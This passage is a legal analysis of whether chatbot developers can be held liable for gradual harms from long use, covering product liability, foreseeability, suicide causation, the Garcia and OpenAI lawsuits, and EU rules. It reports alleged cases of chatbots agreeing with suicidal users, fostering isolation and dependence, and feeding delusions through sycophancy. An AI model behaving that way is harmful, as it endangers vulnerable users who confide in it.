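A product can be defective because of its design or because it lacks an adequate warning. Under the Third Restatement's volume on products, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced its foreseeable risks. The California Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991) summarises that state's two tests for a defective design. The plaintiff can show either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a reasonably foreseeable way, or that the risks of the design outweighed its benefits. The first test requires the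 manufacturer to foresee how people will use the product, but not necessarily how the product will harm them. A companion app's maker would find it hard to argue that nightly conversations about loneliness were an unforeseeable use.

Knowledge matters more directly for warnings, because nobody can describe an unknown danger. In English law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 gives producers a similar defence for defects they could not have been expected to discover given what science knew at the time. The Act covers goods, and it is doubtful whether that includes an online app.

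### Asbestos, tetracycline and slow harm

The closest precedents for gradual chatbot harms involve diseases that appear years after exposure. Clarence Borel breathed asbestos dust while installing insulation from 1936 to 1969. He developed asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and then cancer, and died before his case came to trial. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit upheld a verdict against the insulation manufacturers for failing to warn him.

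Each exposure could add to the damage, and nobody could tell which ones had made Borel ill. The court still held the manufacturers liable. It also held them to an expert's knowledge, so they had to keep up with research and test their own products in proportion to the danger. They could not "rely unquestioningly on others to sound the hue and cry". None had ever tested how their products affected the workers who used them. A chatbot developer held to that standard could not just wait for academics to run a long trial.

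The evidence in *Borel* also shows how a short study can mislead. In 1945, researchers examined insulation workers in naval shipyards, found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. But 95% of those workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty years to become diagnosable. A 1965 study of 1,522 insulation workers found signs of it in almost half, and in over 90% of those with more than forty years' experience. A developer who cited a four-week trial as proof that a year's use was safe would make the same mistake.

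Borel knew that the dust was bad for him but not that it could kill him. The jury found that he had been careless too, but awarded him $79,436.24 under strict liability, which doesn't require proof of negligence. A chatbot user who knows that she spends too long online may similarly not know that she risks a psychiatric illness.

The Fifth Circuit also relied on an earlier case in which a vaccine gave polio to about one person in a million, and the court rejected the argument that so small a risk needed no warning. A low rate therefore doesn't automatically excuse failing to warn of a severe harm.

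A claimant will find it harder to prove that a chatbot caused delusions or a suicide than that asbestos caused asbestosis, because delusions and suicide have many causes and asbestosis has only one.

Courts have disagreed about whether manufacturers are liable for dangers that nobody could have discovered in time. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that asbestos manufacturers could not have known of the danger, and still held them strictly liable for failing to warn. The court reasoned that the product was unsafe whatever its makers knew, and that they should compensate the people it had injured.

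Two years later, the New Jersey Supreme Court changed its approach in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman had grey teeth because she had taken a tetracycline antibiotic as a small child, between 1960 and 1963. The court held that drug manufacturers must warn of dangers they know about, or should know about from reasonably available information. It confined *Beshada* to its circumstances, but it made the manufacturer prove that the information had not been available. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey continued to apply *Beshada*'s stricter rule to asbestos manufacturers in *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1986).

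The dispute in *Feldman* over what the company should have known resembles the one over chatbots. A 1956 article had reported that tetracycline accumulated in the teeth of mice. In 1959, researchers reported dark stains on the teeth of 40 of 50 children who had taken massive doses for cystic fibrosis. Feldman's expert thought the company should have started investigating in 1956. The company's expert replied that the children were a special group and that only controlled studies could settle the matter. A chatbot company could similarly argue that early reports from Replika users involved unusually heavy use, such as five hours a day, and that controlled studies were needed.

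California also limits the duty to warn to known or knowable risks. Carl Anderson worked near asbestos in a naval shipyard from 1941 to 1976, and the manufacturers he sued wanted to present evidence that scientists at the time could not have known of the risk. The California Supreme Court allowed it, because otherwise a manufacturer would become the "virtual insurer" of its product. This rule protects a developer from liability for failing to warn of an undiscoverable harm, but offers much less protection if a month-long test could have revealed the harm.

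A claimant who shows that a warning was missing must also show that it would have made a difference. In 2020 the New Jersey Supreme Court restated the presumption that a worker who receives an adequate warning will follow it, though the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise. That presumption is sensible for someone deciding whether to wear a mask, but weaker for someone who already believes that a chatbot is sending him secret messages.

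### Dangers discovered after release

A product may have been reasonably safe by the standards of its release date and still require a warning later. Section 10 of the Third Restatement's products volume sets out when a reasonable seller would give one:

- the seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk
- it can identify the people at risk, who probably don't know about it
- it can reach them with a warning they can act on
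- the risk is great enough to justify the trouble

A chatbot company can message all its users at any time, so it should easily meet the conditions about identifying and reaching people, whereas a company that sold toasters ten years ago may not know who owns them now. The chatbot company also continues to run the service, so a court could judge each month's operation by what the company knew that month. English courts also recognise a continuing duty to warn of newly discovered dangers.

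### When suicide breaks the chain of causation

American courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, an independent act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. They made exceptions when the wrongdoer's conduct had caused a mental illness that left the person unable to understand or resist the act, or when the wrongdoer had a special responsibility for the person, as a prison or psychiatric hospital does.

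Under the more general rule in section 34 of the Third Restatement, a later act does not end a defendant's liability if the resulting harm came from one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct negligent. If a company was negligent because its chatbot encouraged suicidal users, a user's later suicide would not by itself end the company's liability, because suicide was the risk the company should have guarded against.

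English courts have reached similar results. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), police failed to prevent the suicide of a prisoner they knew was at risk. The House of Lords held them liable even though he was of sound mind, but halved the damages because he was partly responsible. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a factory machine badly injured a man, who became depressed and died by suicide almost six years later. His employer was liable because his depression was a foreseeable result of the accident and had led to his death.

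A family suing a chatbot company must still show that the company owed a duty. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that church counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to prevent a young man's suicide. A chatbot company could compare itself to those counsellors. If the chatbot's replies actively made the death more likely, the family would answer that it did more than fail to prevent it.

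### Three claims against one app

Suppose a company released a companion app for adults in January 2025 after testing only single replies. Nina now talks to it for five hours a day, has lost touch with her friends and panics whenever the service is down. Omar, who had no psychiatric history, spent five weeks developing a theory of prime numbers with it and ended up in hospital with psychosis. Peter told it about his suicidal thoughts for three months. Its replies were sympathetic, but it began to agree that nobody would miss him and rarely mentioned other help. He died by suicide, and his parents are suing.

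Nina's harm was the easiest to foresee, since researchers had described emotional dependence among Replika users in 2022. But she may have the weakest claim. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that American negligence law only imposes a duty to avoid causing purely emotional injury in narrow circumstances. Nina's best argument may be section 47 of the Third Restatement, which allows claims for serious emotional harm from activities or relationships in which carelessness is especially likely to cause it. Traditional examples include mishandling a body before a funeral. A court could add companion apps, though it might worry about where to stop. In England, Nina would normally need a recognised psychiatric illness, not just distress or loneliness.

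Omar has a diagnosis, but he has to persuade the court to describe his harm broadly. By January 2025 a psychiatrist had publicly suggested that chatbots might feed delusions, although he was writing about people prone to psychosis. The thin-skull rule would help if Omar had a hidden vulnerability, provided some psychological injury was foreseeable in an ordinary user. It would not make the company pay for an illness he would have had anyway. If the app worsened a psychosis that had already begun, he could recover only for the worsening.

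Peter's parents can show that this kind of death was foreseeable, because newspapers had reported a similar one in Belgium in 2023. Under section 34, his suicide would probably not break the chain of causation if the company was negligent in how the app responded to suicidal users. The parents would have more trouble if they could prove only that the company negligently failed to limit late-night use, because a court might see lost sleep as the main risk of that failure. They would also have to show that he would probably have lived if the app had responded properly.

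### Was it negligent to skip a 30-day test?

All three claimants say that the company should have simulated a month of use before release. American courts sometimes analyse such claims with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand wrote that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. Zipursky describes section 3 of the Third Restatement as a version of this in words, with one refinement. The likelihood and severity that count are those a reasonable person would have foreseen, not those that emerge later.

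A test doesn't prevent harm by itself. It has to reveal the problem, and the company then has to fix it. The expected saving is therefore

*N* × *r* × *L* × *d* × *f*

where *N* is the number of users, *r* the chance that the app severely harms a user within a year, *L* the average loss, *d* the chance that the test reveals the problem, and *f* the share of the harm that a fix would prevent. Suppose that the app has 2 million users, the average loss is $1 million, *d* is 50% and *f* is 40%. Testing, delay and repairs would cost $1.5 million.

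| Rate of severe harm | Expected cases per year | Expected loss | Saving from the test | Negligent to skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | $20 million | $4 million | Yes |
| 1 in 500,000 | 4 | $4 million | $0.8 million | No |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 | $2 million | $0.4 million | No |

The full test is worth its cost if the rate of severe harm is above about one in 267,000, but nobody knows the real rate well enough to say whether it is. Suppose a reasonable developer in January 2025 saw a one-in-four chance that the rate was one in 100,000 and otherwise expected no severe harm. The expected saving would be $1 million, less than the full test would cost, so the developer could reasonably skip it. But a smaller test that cost $300,000 and was half as likely to reveal the problem would have an expected saving of $500,000, so skipping that one too would be negligent.

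Harm like Nina's could also change the result. If 1% of users became dependent and each lost the equivalent of $500, the total loss would be $10 million, and the full test would prevent $2 million of it. Whether a jury may count that sum depends partly on whether the law recognises this kind of harm, and Nina faces the same obstacle in her own claim.

A claimant who proves negligence generally also has to prove causation on the balance of probabilities, which means more than 50%. With these numbers, the full test had only a 20% chance of preventing a given user's injury (50% × 40%), so the company could be clearly negligent for skipping it and still defeat most individual claims. Omar would have a stronger case if his log contained exactly the pattern that the test was designed to find. If the test had a 90% chance of revealing that pattern, and the fix a 60% chance of preventing his illness,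 the combined chance would be 54%.

### Does AI strain the idea of foreseeability?

Some scholars think AI behaves too unpredictably for these rules to work well. Scherer warned in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) that courts might treat what an AI system learns after release as a superseding cause, since its designers can't predict what it will experience. Victims could then be left with nobody to sue. A chatbot company could similarly blame a chatbot's behaviour on months of conversation with one user. But the company chose to sell adapting to the user as a feature, and Scherer notes that designers of learning systems intend them to act in unforeseen ways.

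Ryan Calo, a law professor, imagines a hybrid car that learns to save fuel by running its engine overnight in the garage, which kills the family with carbon monoxide. Its designers had expected crashes but not poisoning. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) quotes the example but suggests that such surprises are unlikely, because AI products of the time each had a single purpose. A medical system that made a mistake, for example, would cause the usual injuries from bad medical advice.

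Selbst expected the kind of harm to become hard to foresee only with more general AI, and chatbots are now general enough for that. For example, someone who starts using a chatbot to rewrite a CV can end up using it in place of friends. He also suggested that knowing an AI could do almost anything might widen the range of harm that courts consider foreseeable. He worried more about professionals who use AI, such as doctors, because they may know that a system sometimes makes mistakes but have no way to recognise one. Individual errors are then unforeseeable in practice even if they are foreseeable in law. A developer is in a better position than a doctor because it can run the same conversation thousands of times.

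*Acting with AI*, by Yao (2026), observes that an AI agent may cause harm through actions that the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* (2026) calls the resulting problem a "foreseeability gap" and proposes basing liability on why the AI failed.

Others think existing law can cope, including two whose views Abungu summarises. Gabriel Weil would hold developers liable if they could have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm, and Maarten Herbosch thinks a foreseeable category of harm is enough. Abungu goes further for AI agents that act with little human oversight, arguing that developers chose to build systems that are hard to interpret and so should not benefit from the resulting unpredictability. Abungu therefore thinks courts should recognise broad categories of foreseeable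 injury at the duty stage, while juries continue to examine the facts of breach and proximate cause.

For harm from long chatbot use, the second group has the better case on foreseeability. The broad kinds of harm resemble ones people had predicted, and *Hughes* suggests that an unexpected route to a foreseeable injury is no defence. Proof of causation and the limited duty to prevent emotional harm are bigger obstacles than foreseeability for most claimants. Ramakrishnan would extend that duty to cases where an AI system does something closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. When a model has clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a child's suicide, he would also let a jury infer negligence from the behaviour itself.

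Ramakrishnan also warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. If a company runs a 30-day simulation and sees users withdrawing from their friends, a plaintiff's lawyer can later show the results to a jury, whereas a company that never ran one can claim ignorance and leave the plaintiff to prove that it should have known. He concludes that lawsuits after the harm are not enough, and that government bodies or independent experts should check that developers are looking for these risks.

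## How have courts treated these claims against chatbot companies?

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. In *ai chatbot lawsuits*, Moen (2026) found no such decision up to 25 October, and none seems to have followed. Moen checked federal court records and the websites of attorneys general but not the California state courts, where many of the families suing OpenAI have filed, though a verdict against OpenAI there would have been national news.

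A judge has ruled that one mother's allegations about foreseeability, if true, were enough for her case to continue. No judge has decided more than that about foreseeability in a chatbot case, though juries have gone further against social media companies.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies (the maker of Character.AI), its two founders, and Google in October 2024, after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they support a plausible legal claim. In her *Order* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims proceed.

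The defendants argued that they owed no duty to prevent Setzer's suicide. In Florida, someone who takes custody of a person, as a hospital does, can owe such a duty. Garcia conceded that the defendants never had physical custody of her son and argued that controlling the chatbot was enough, but Conway noted that she cited no authority for this.

Conway found a duty on another basis. Under a 1992 Florida Supreme Court decision, *McCain v. Florida Power*, a duty arises when a defendant's activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and the defendant is in a position to control that risk. Garcia had made many allegations that the defendants knew of the dangers. For example, she alleged that Google had refused in 2021 to release an earlier chatbot the founders had worked on, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that Google employees had worried users would read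 too much meaning into a chatbot's text. Conway concluded that releasing Character.AI had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control.

Her discussion of duty takes about two pages and describes the risk only as "harm". She did not have to decide whether anyone could have foreseen a suicide after ten months of use, because in Florida that more specific question is part of proximate cause, which a jury normally decides. A concern that people will read too much into a chatbot's words is also quite different from a prediction that a boy will die.

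On product liability, Conway held that Character.AI is a product for claims that arise from defects in the app, but not for claims that arise from "ideas or expressions within the app". The design complaints she listed included the lack of age checks and characters programmed with human mannerisms, such as stuttering.

That distinction will be hard to apply to harm from long use. Memory is clearly a design feature, while a reply telling Ruth that rest is a reasonable choice looks more like expression. Sycophancy is both, because it appears only in a chatbot's words but comes partly from the reward signals that a company chose for training. A plaintiff would therefore do better to challenge the training than the individual replies.

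The order contains little about causation. The defendants disputed whether a warning would have made a difference, since Garcia had not claimed to monitor her son's technology use or to read software warnings. Conway held that she didn't have to claim either at this stage, because she had alleged she would have kept him off the app if she had known its dangers. According to the complaint, his parents had taken him to a therapist, who didn't know about the app and blamed social media. A warning to parents may work better than one to a user who is already attached to a chatbot, because the parents can still act on it.

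Conway permanently dismissed one claim, that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia. She wrote that such a claim in Florida typically requires offensive physical contact, and Setzer interacted with the chatbot only through a screen.

### How much the ruling settled

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case. Judge Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, but at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. If a later court holds that it is, the First Amendment could defeat many claims even if the harm was foreseeable.

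No appeal court reviewed Judge Conway's decision. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by a free-speech group, criticises her First Amendment analysis as cursory and explains that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. In July 2025, Conway refused permission for an early appeal, according to the National Law Review. Other judges may find her reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it.

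In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman expects the ruling to encourage more lawsuits but suggests that early wins like this may offer plaintiffs "false hope". That caution seems right, because the ruling is good evidence that a detailed complaint can survive a motion to dismiss but weak evidence of who would win at trial.

Garcia's case did not go to trial. The parties told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had agreed to settle in principle, and on 15 October Garcia dismissed the case "with prejudice", which means she can't bring the same claims again. Families' suits against the company in Texas, Colorado and New York also ended in October. Moen quotes a filing in the New York case that describes a "global settlement" with numerous claimants. The terms of Garcia's settlement are not in the court record. Companies settle for many reasons, including cost and publicity,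 so the agreements don't show whether a jury would have found the harm foreseeable.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October, so the first trial of a chatbot company is less likely to involve Character.AI.

### The California cases against OpenAI

Most of the arguments about foreseeability now concern ChatGPT. On 3 February, in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy joined the Raine family's suit with 11 others, including Allan Brooks's, so that one judge could manage them together. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. Murphy paused all 12 cases until that judge was in place and barred further challenges to the complaints until then.

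This decision was procedural. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the court in the Raine case has not resolved duty, defect or causation. Claims from four more people reached the San Francisco court on 14 October 2026, and according to Bernard and Hendrix, the claimants' lawyers expect them to join the existing group of cases.

The plaintiffs who asked the Superior Court of California to coordinate the cases blame the product's design for psychological dependence. They cite its memory of intimate details, human-like manner, sycophancy, prolonging of conversations, and constant availability, which they say can displace human relationships. One of the clearest allegations of gradual harm concerns Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23. His parents claim that he began using ChatGPT for homework and that, over months of conversation, it encouraged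 him to isolate himself, which made him mentally ill (McGuireWoods, 2025).

The Raines also make a strict liability claim, which *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (Ayanian, 2026) describes as based on what an ordinary customer would expect. Their negligence claim depends more on what OpenAI should have anticipated, and both sides have arguments about that.

OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations only after Adam Raine's death. To show that the company knew sooner, his family needs earlier evidence, such as internal test results or staff warnings. The alleged flags from OpenAI's moderation system may be the most useful, because they concern his messages and date from the months when he was using ChatGPT.

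OpenAI argues that Raine's use of ChatGPT was unforeseeable and violated its terms of service. In California, misuse completely defeats a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. It was hardly that extraordinary for a teenager to confide in a chatbot in 2025. The breach of terms could still reduce the damages if a jury divided responsibility between OpenAI and Raine.

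OpenAI says Raine had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT. This is a serious argument against causation, because it makes it harder to prove that he would have lived if he had never used the chatbot. It is a weaker argument against foreseeability, because a service as large as ChatGPT will always have some suicidal users.

OpenAI counts at least 100 referrals to help. These support the family's case on foreseeability because they show that OpenAI had foreseen suicidal users and prepared a response for them. They also show that OpenAI took some care, which supports its defense on breach. A jury would have to decide whether repeating the same advice was still reasonable after dozens of referrals had apparently made no difference.

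OpenAI's stronger defences are therefore about breach and causation, and the full transcripts will matter to both. In December 2025 OpenAI said that the family had chosen to keep only some of the transcripts under seal, and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

### Other rulings involving OpenAI

On 13 April 2026, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, ruled in *Lyons v. OpenAI*, which concerns a murder-suicide and a mentally ill man's delusions. He let the case run at the same time as a similar one in state court, as Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* explains. He did not decide whether OpenAI should have foreseen the deaths. Hagens Berman, the plaintiff's law firm, headlines the result "Motion to Dismiss Denied", but OpenAI had argued only that the federal court should leave the matter to the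 state case.

The same day, California state judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The man's former girlfriend alleges that ChatGPT fuelled his delusions about her. This was an emergency order to prevent harm before the hearing, so it does not establish that OpenAI did anything wrong.

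Her allegations are unusual because they concern warnings about a specific user. eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions* reports her claim that OpenAI deactivated the user's account in August 2025 after an automated safety flag, then restored it after a human review. She says she sent the company a formal abuse notice that November. If these claims are true, she can argue that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger without relying on general research about delusions.

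OpenAI makes the opposite argument in a case about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In September 2026 it told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI is describing the risk as one man's plan, while a plaintiff would describe it as the risk that a chatbot might help a violent user, which is much easier to foresee.

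An earlier defamation case shows that a company can foresee a harm and still win. A man named Walters sued OpenAI over false statements ChatGPT made about him. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reports that the judge found OpenAI had taken reasonable care, because it had worked to reduce such errors and repeatedly warned users about them. The judge wrote that holding OpenAI liable merely for running a system that could make mistakes would be strict liability, not negligence. The warnings were about factual errors, so the decision helps OpenAI less against someone who says nobody warned her about emotional dependence.

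### The social media verdicts

Two juries ruled against social media companies in March 2026. In California, jurors found Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's addiction and the harm it caused her, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. Northeastern University says the jury found Meta negligent for making its features addictive to children and teenagers. In New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had misled users and failed to protect children from exploitation. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) puts social media verdicts at $375 million.

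The California verdict is the closest a jury has come to addressing gradual chatbot harm. Addiction develops through repeated use, and the jury held the companies responsible for features that encouraged it. The jury had to decide only whether these companies had been careless and had harmed this woman, not what share of all users became addicted.

Her lawyers focused on design partly to avoid Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. Plaintiffs suing chatbot companies make similar claims about design. Section 230 may also be less of an obstacle for them, since a chatbot's replies come from the company's own model.

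But the verdict does not bind courts hearing chatbot cases, and it concerned features that appealed to children, whom jurors may be more willing to protect than an adult such as Brooks. Plaintiffs may also find it hard to prove that the chatbot was responsible, according to Wihbey, an academic interviewed by Northeastern University. They do have one advantage over social media users, because they have a complete record of what the product wrote to them.

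Courts have also disagreed about whether school districts can sue social media companies for the cost of harm to their pupils. In February, a federal judge refused to dismiss a Kentucky district's claims, which resemble those of more than 1,000 other districts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Lose Last Bid to Avoid Trials With Schools* (2026). In November, a California appeals court ruled that four districts could not sue for negligence or nuisance, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. The disagreement could matter to people harmed by someone else's chatbot use, such as Ruth's sister, although a school district is much further removed from the user than a relative.

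### The states' suits and claims that don't depend on foreseeability

Meta settled with a group of states for $16.7 billion in August 2026, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026). On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards for ChatGPT, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Florida sued in June, and its suit also seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Nine state courts, including Florida's, may now consider many of the same claims.

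The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They also allege that it used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to keep people engaged and make them dependent, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. Bernard and Hendrix note that the complaints share long identical passages, so the suits don't amount to eight independent investigations. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

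These suits rely mainly on consumer protection law, where foreseeability is largely not an issue. In Florida, for example, a consumer suing over a deceptive practice has to prove a deceptive act or unfair practice, causation and actual damages. Garcia's deceptive practices claim survived the motion to dismiss because she alleged that Character.AI's characters insisted they were real people and that her son believed it. An attorney general often doesn't have to prove that a particular consumer was harmed.

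| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove about the company | Must the harm have been foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | It took less than reasonable care | Yes |
| Failure to warn, in California | It did not adequately warn of a known or knowable risk | In effect, yes |
| Design defect, judged by consumers' expectations | Its product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect | No, but the way of using the product must have been |
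| Deceptive trade practice | It misled consumers | No |
| Unjust enrichment | It unfairly kept a benefit that the plaintiff gave it | No |
| Breach of privacy law | It collected data unlawfully | No |

What OpenAI knew may still matter in the states' cases. Evidence that staff had warned of dangers would make its public claims of safety look more misleading, and some states impose penalties only for wilful violations.

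Deception claims also give developers less reason to fix their chatbots than negligence claims do. A developer worried about negligence has a reason to test its chatbot over a simulated month and fix any problems it finds, but one worried only about deception could leave the chatbot as it is and stop calling it safe.

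## What do statutes and regulators require developers to anticipate?

A statute can require a company to look for a chatbot's dangers before anyone gets hurt, but the main laws in the European Union, China, New York and California seldom require this for harm from long use. None expressly requires a developer to test a chatbot over weeks of conversation before release, although China's rules come close. Most require notices, a plan for users in crisis, or reports to a regulator.

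### The EU's duty to manage risk

Article 9 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires the provider of a "high-risk" system to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, test the system before release, and keep this work up to date for as long as the system is in use. The provider must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. Using a CV-writing tool as a confidant would probably qualify. A provider who took Article 9 seriously would find it hard to justify testing only single replies.

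But the chatbot Ruth used is not high-risk. The Act applies that label only to AI in certain regulated products and AI for listed uses, such as sorting job applicants. Companionship and general conversation are not listed, but emotion recognition is, so a companion app that infers feelings from a user's voice could qualify. An app that infers feelings from typed words would normally not qualify, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition requires biometric data. A therapy chatbot could also be high-risk if it needed outside approval as a medical device.

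The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July, gives even these providers more time to prepare. It postponed the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the amendments' introduction, technical standards were late and compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

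Developers of nearly every chatbot must tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and the amendments did not delay it. It will do little about emotional dependence, because people can become attached to something they know is a machine.

### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the EU AI Act applies to all AI systems, not just high-risk ones, and its ban on harmful manipulation has been in force since 2 February 2025. Recital 29, an explanatory passage in the Act, refers to "harms that may be accumulated over time" and says that the provider need not have intended them. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties.

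According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, four conditions must all hold:

- someone markets, puts into service or uses the system
- it deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- these distort a person's behaviour, impairing her ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes one she would not otherwise have made
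- the result is significant harm, or is reasonably likely to be

Ruth's decision to put her savings into bookkeeping templates could meet the last two conditions. Her gradual loss of friends fits less well, since it came from many small decisions, none of which did significant harm on its own. It is harder to say whether ordinary sycophancy counts as a manipulative technique. The guidelines say that a system can learn to manipulate without anyone intending it, for example by exploiting the human feedback used to train it. That resembles OpenAI's explanation of its sycophantic GPT-4o update. But the guidelines make an exception for "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate preventive measures where significant harm is reasonably likely. A developer who wants to rely on this exception has to find out what harm is likely, so the ban indirectly gives developers a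 reason to test.

Fines for violating the bans can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission says the bans should be interpreted narrowly because the penalties are so severe. The wording is also vague. *Vague concepts in the EU AI Act will not protect citizens* criticized an earlier draft for this, and the final Act still does not define "purposefully manipulative techniques", so a developer can't tell from it how much a chatbot can agree with users before the agreement counts as manipulative.

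The 2026 amendments show what a more precise rule might look like. They ban systems that can produce sexual images of real people without their consent if this is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. EU legislators have not written a similar ban for emotional dependence. Such a ban would be much harder to enforce, because a tester can reproduce a fake nude image in seconds but might need months to reproduce dependence.

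### Duties on the most capable models

The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks with a large impact across the EU. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote its safety chapter.

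The code requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, but it mainly covers manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that signatories also discuss forecasting. Those forecasts estimate when models will reach more dangerous levels of capability, not how one user will be doing after six months.

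Signatories must also report serious incidents. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that these include serious harm to a person's health that a developer reasonably suspects its model caused. This requirement suits sudden failures better than slow declines. If Ruth went into hospital in week seven, the developer would probably not have to report it, because it would have no reason to suspect its model was the cause.

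### Compensation under the new EU directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes developers pay for injuries from defects even if they were not careless, but it does not specify how they should test. It will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to a European Parliament summary, and it covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, lists AI systems and online software among the products the directive covers.

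Suppose Omar, who developed psychosis after five weeks of talking to a companion app about prime numbers, lives in Lisbon, and the company released the app in January 2027. He has a diagnosis, so the Directive recognises the damage he suffered. Nina, who lost touch with her friends and panics when the service is down, would also need a diagnosis for the Directive to recognise hers.

Omar must then show that the app was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The court considers reasonably foreseeable use, which for a companion app surely includes long nightly conversations. It also considers the effect of any ability to keep learning after release, so the company can't blame someone else for how the app adapted to Omar. If the company still controls the app through updates, the court can assess the app's safety as of a date later than its original release.

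The Directive also makes defects and causation easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to comply. If technical or scientific complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, Omar needs to show only that a defect, or its link to his illness, is likely. The company can then try to disprove it. This would help him where his claim depends on the inner workings of the model, but he would still need some evidence that he wasn't already becoming ill.

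The company has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the app was under its control. The company must prove this defence, which resembles California's rule on knowable risks. The test is objective, so a company gains nothing by avoiding research into its own product. By January 2027, other researchers had simulated a month of companion use and built detectors for risky replies, so a company could hardly argue that nobody could have discovered that its app tends to endorse delusions.

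It would have a better argument if every reply looked harmless and the only sign of a defect was a slightly higher rate of illness. If the illness was rare, detecting the increase would take a study of hundreds of thousands of people. Member states may remove this defence, so the same app could lead to liability in one country but not another.

DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that Recital 13 treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, but the same recital does not count information as a product. A developer could also object, then, that Omar was harmed by information, as a reader might be by an e-book. Omar would reply that the defect was in software that kept agreeing with him. American courts face almost the same dispute after the ruling in Megan Garcia's case.

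### New York and California

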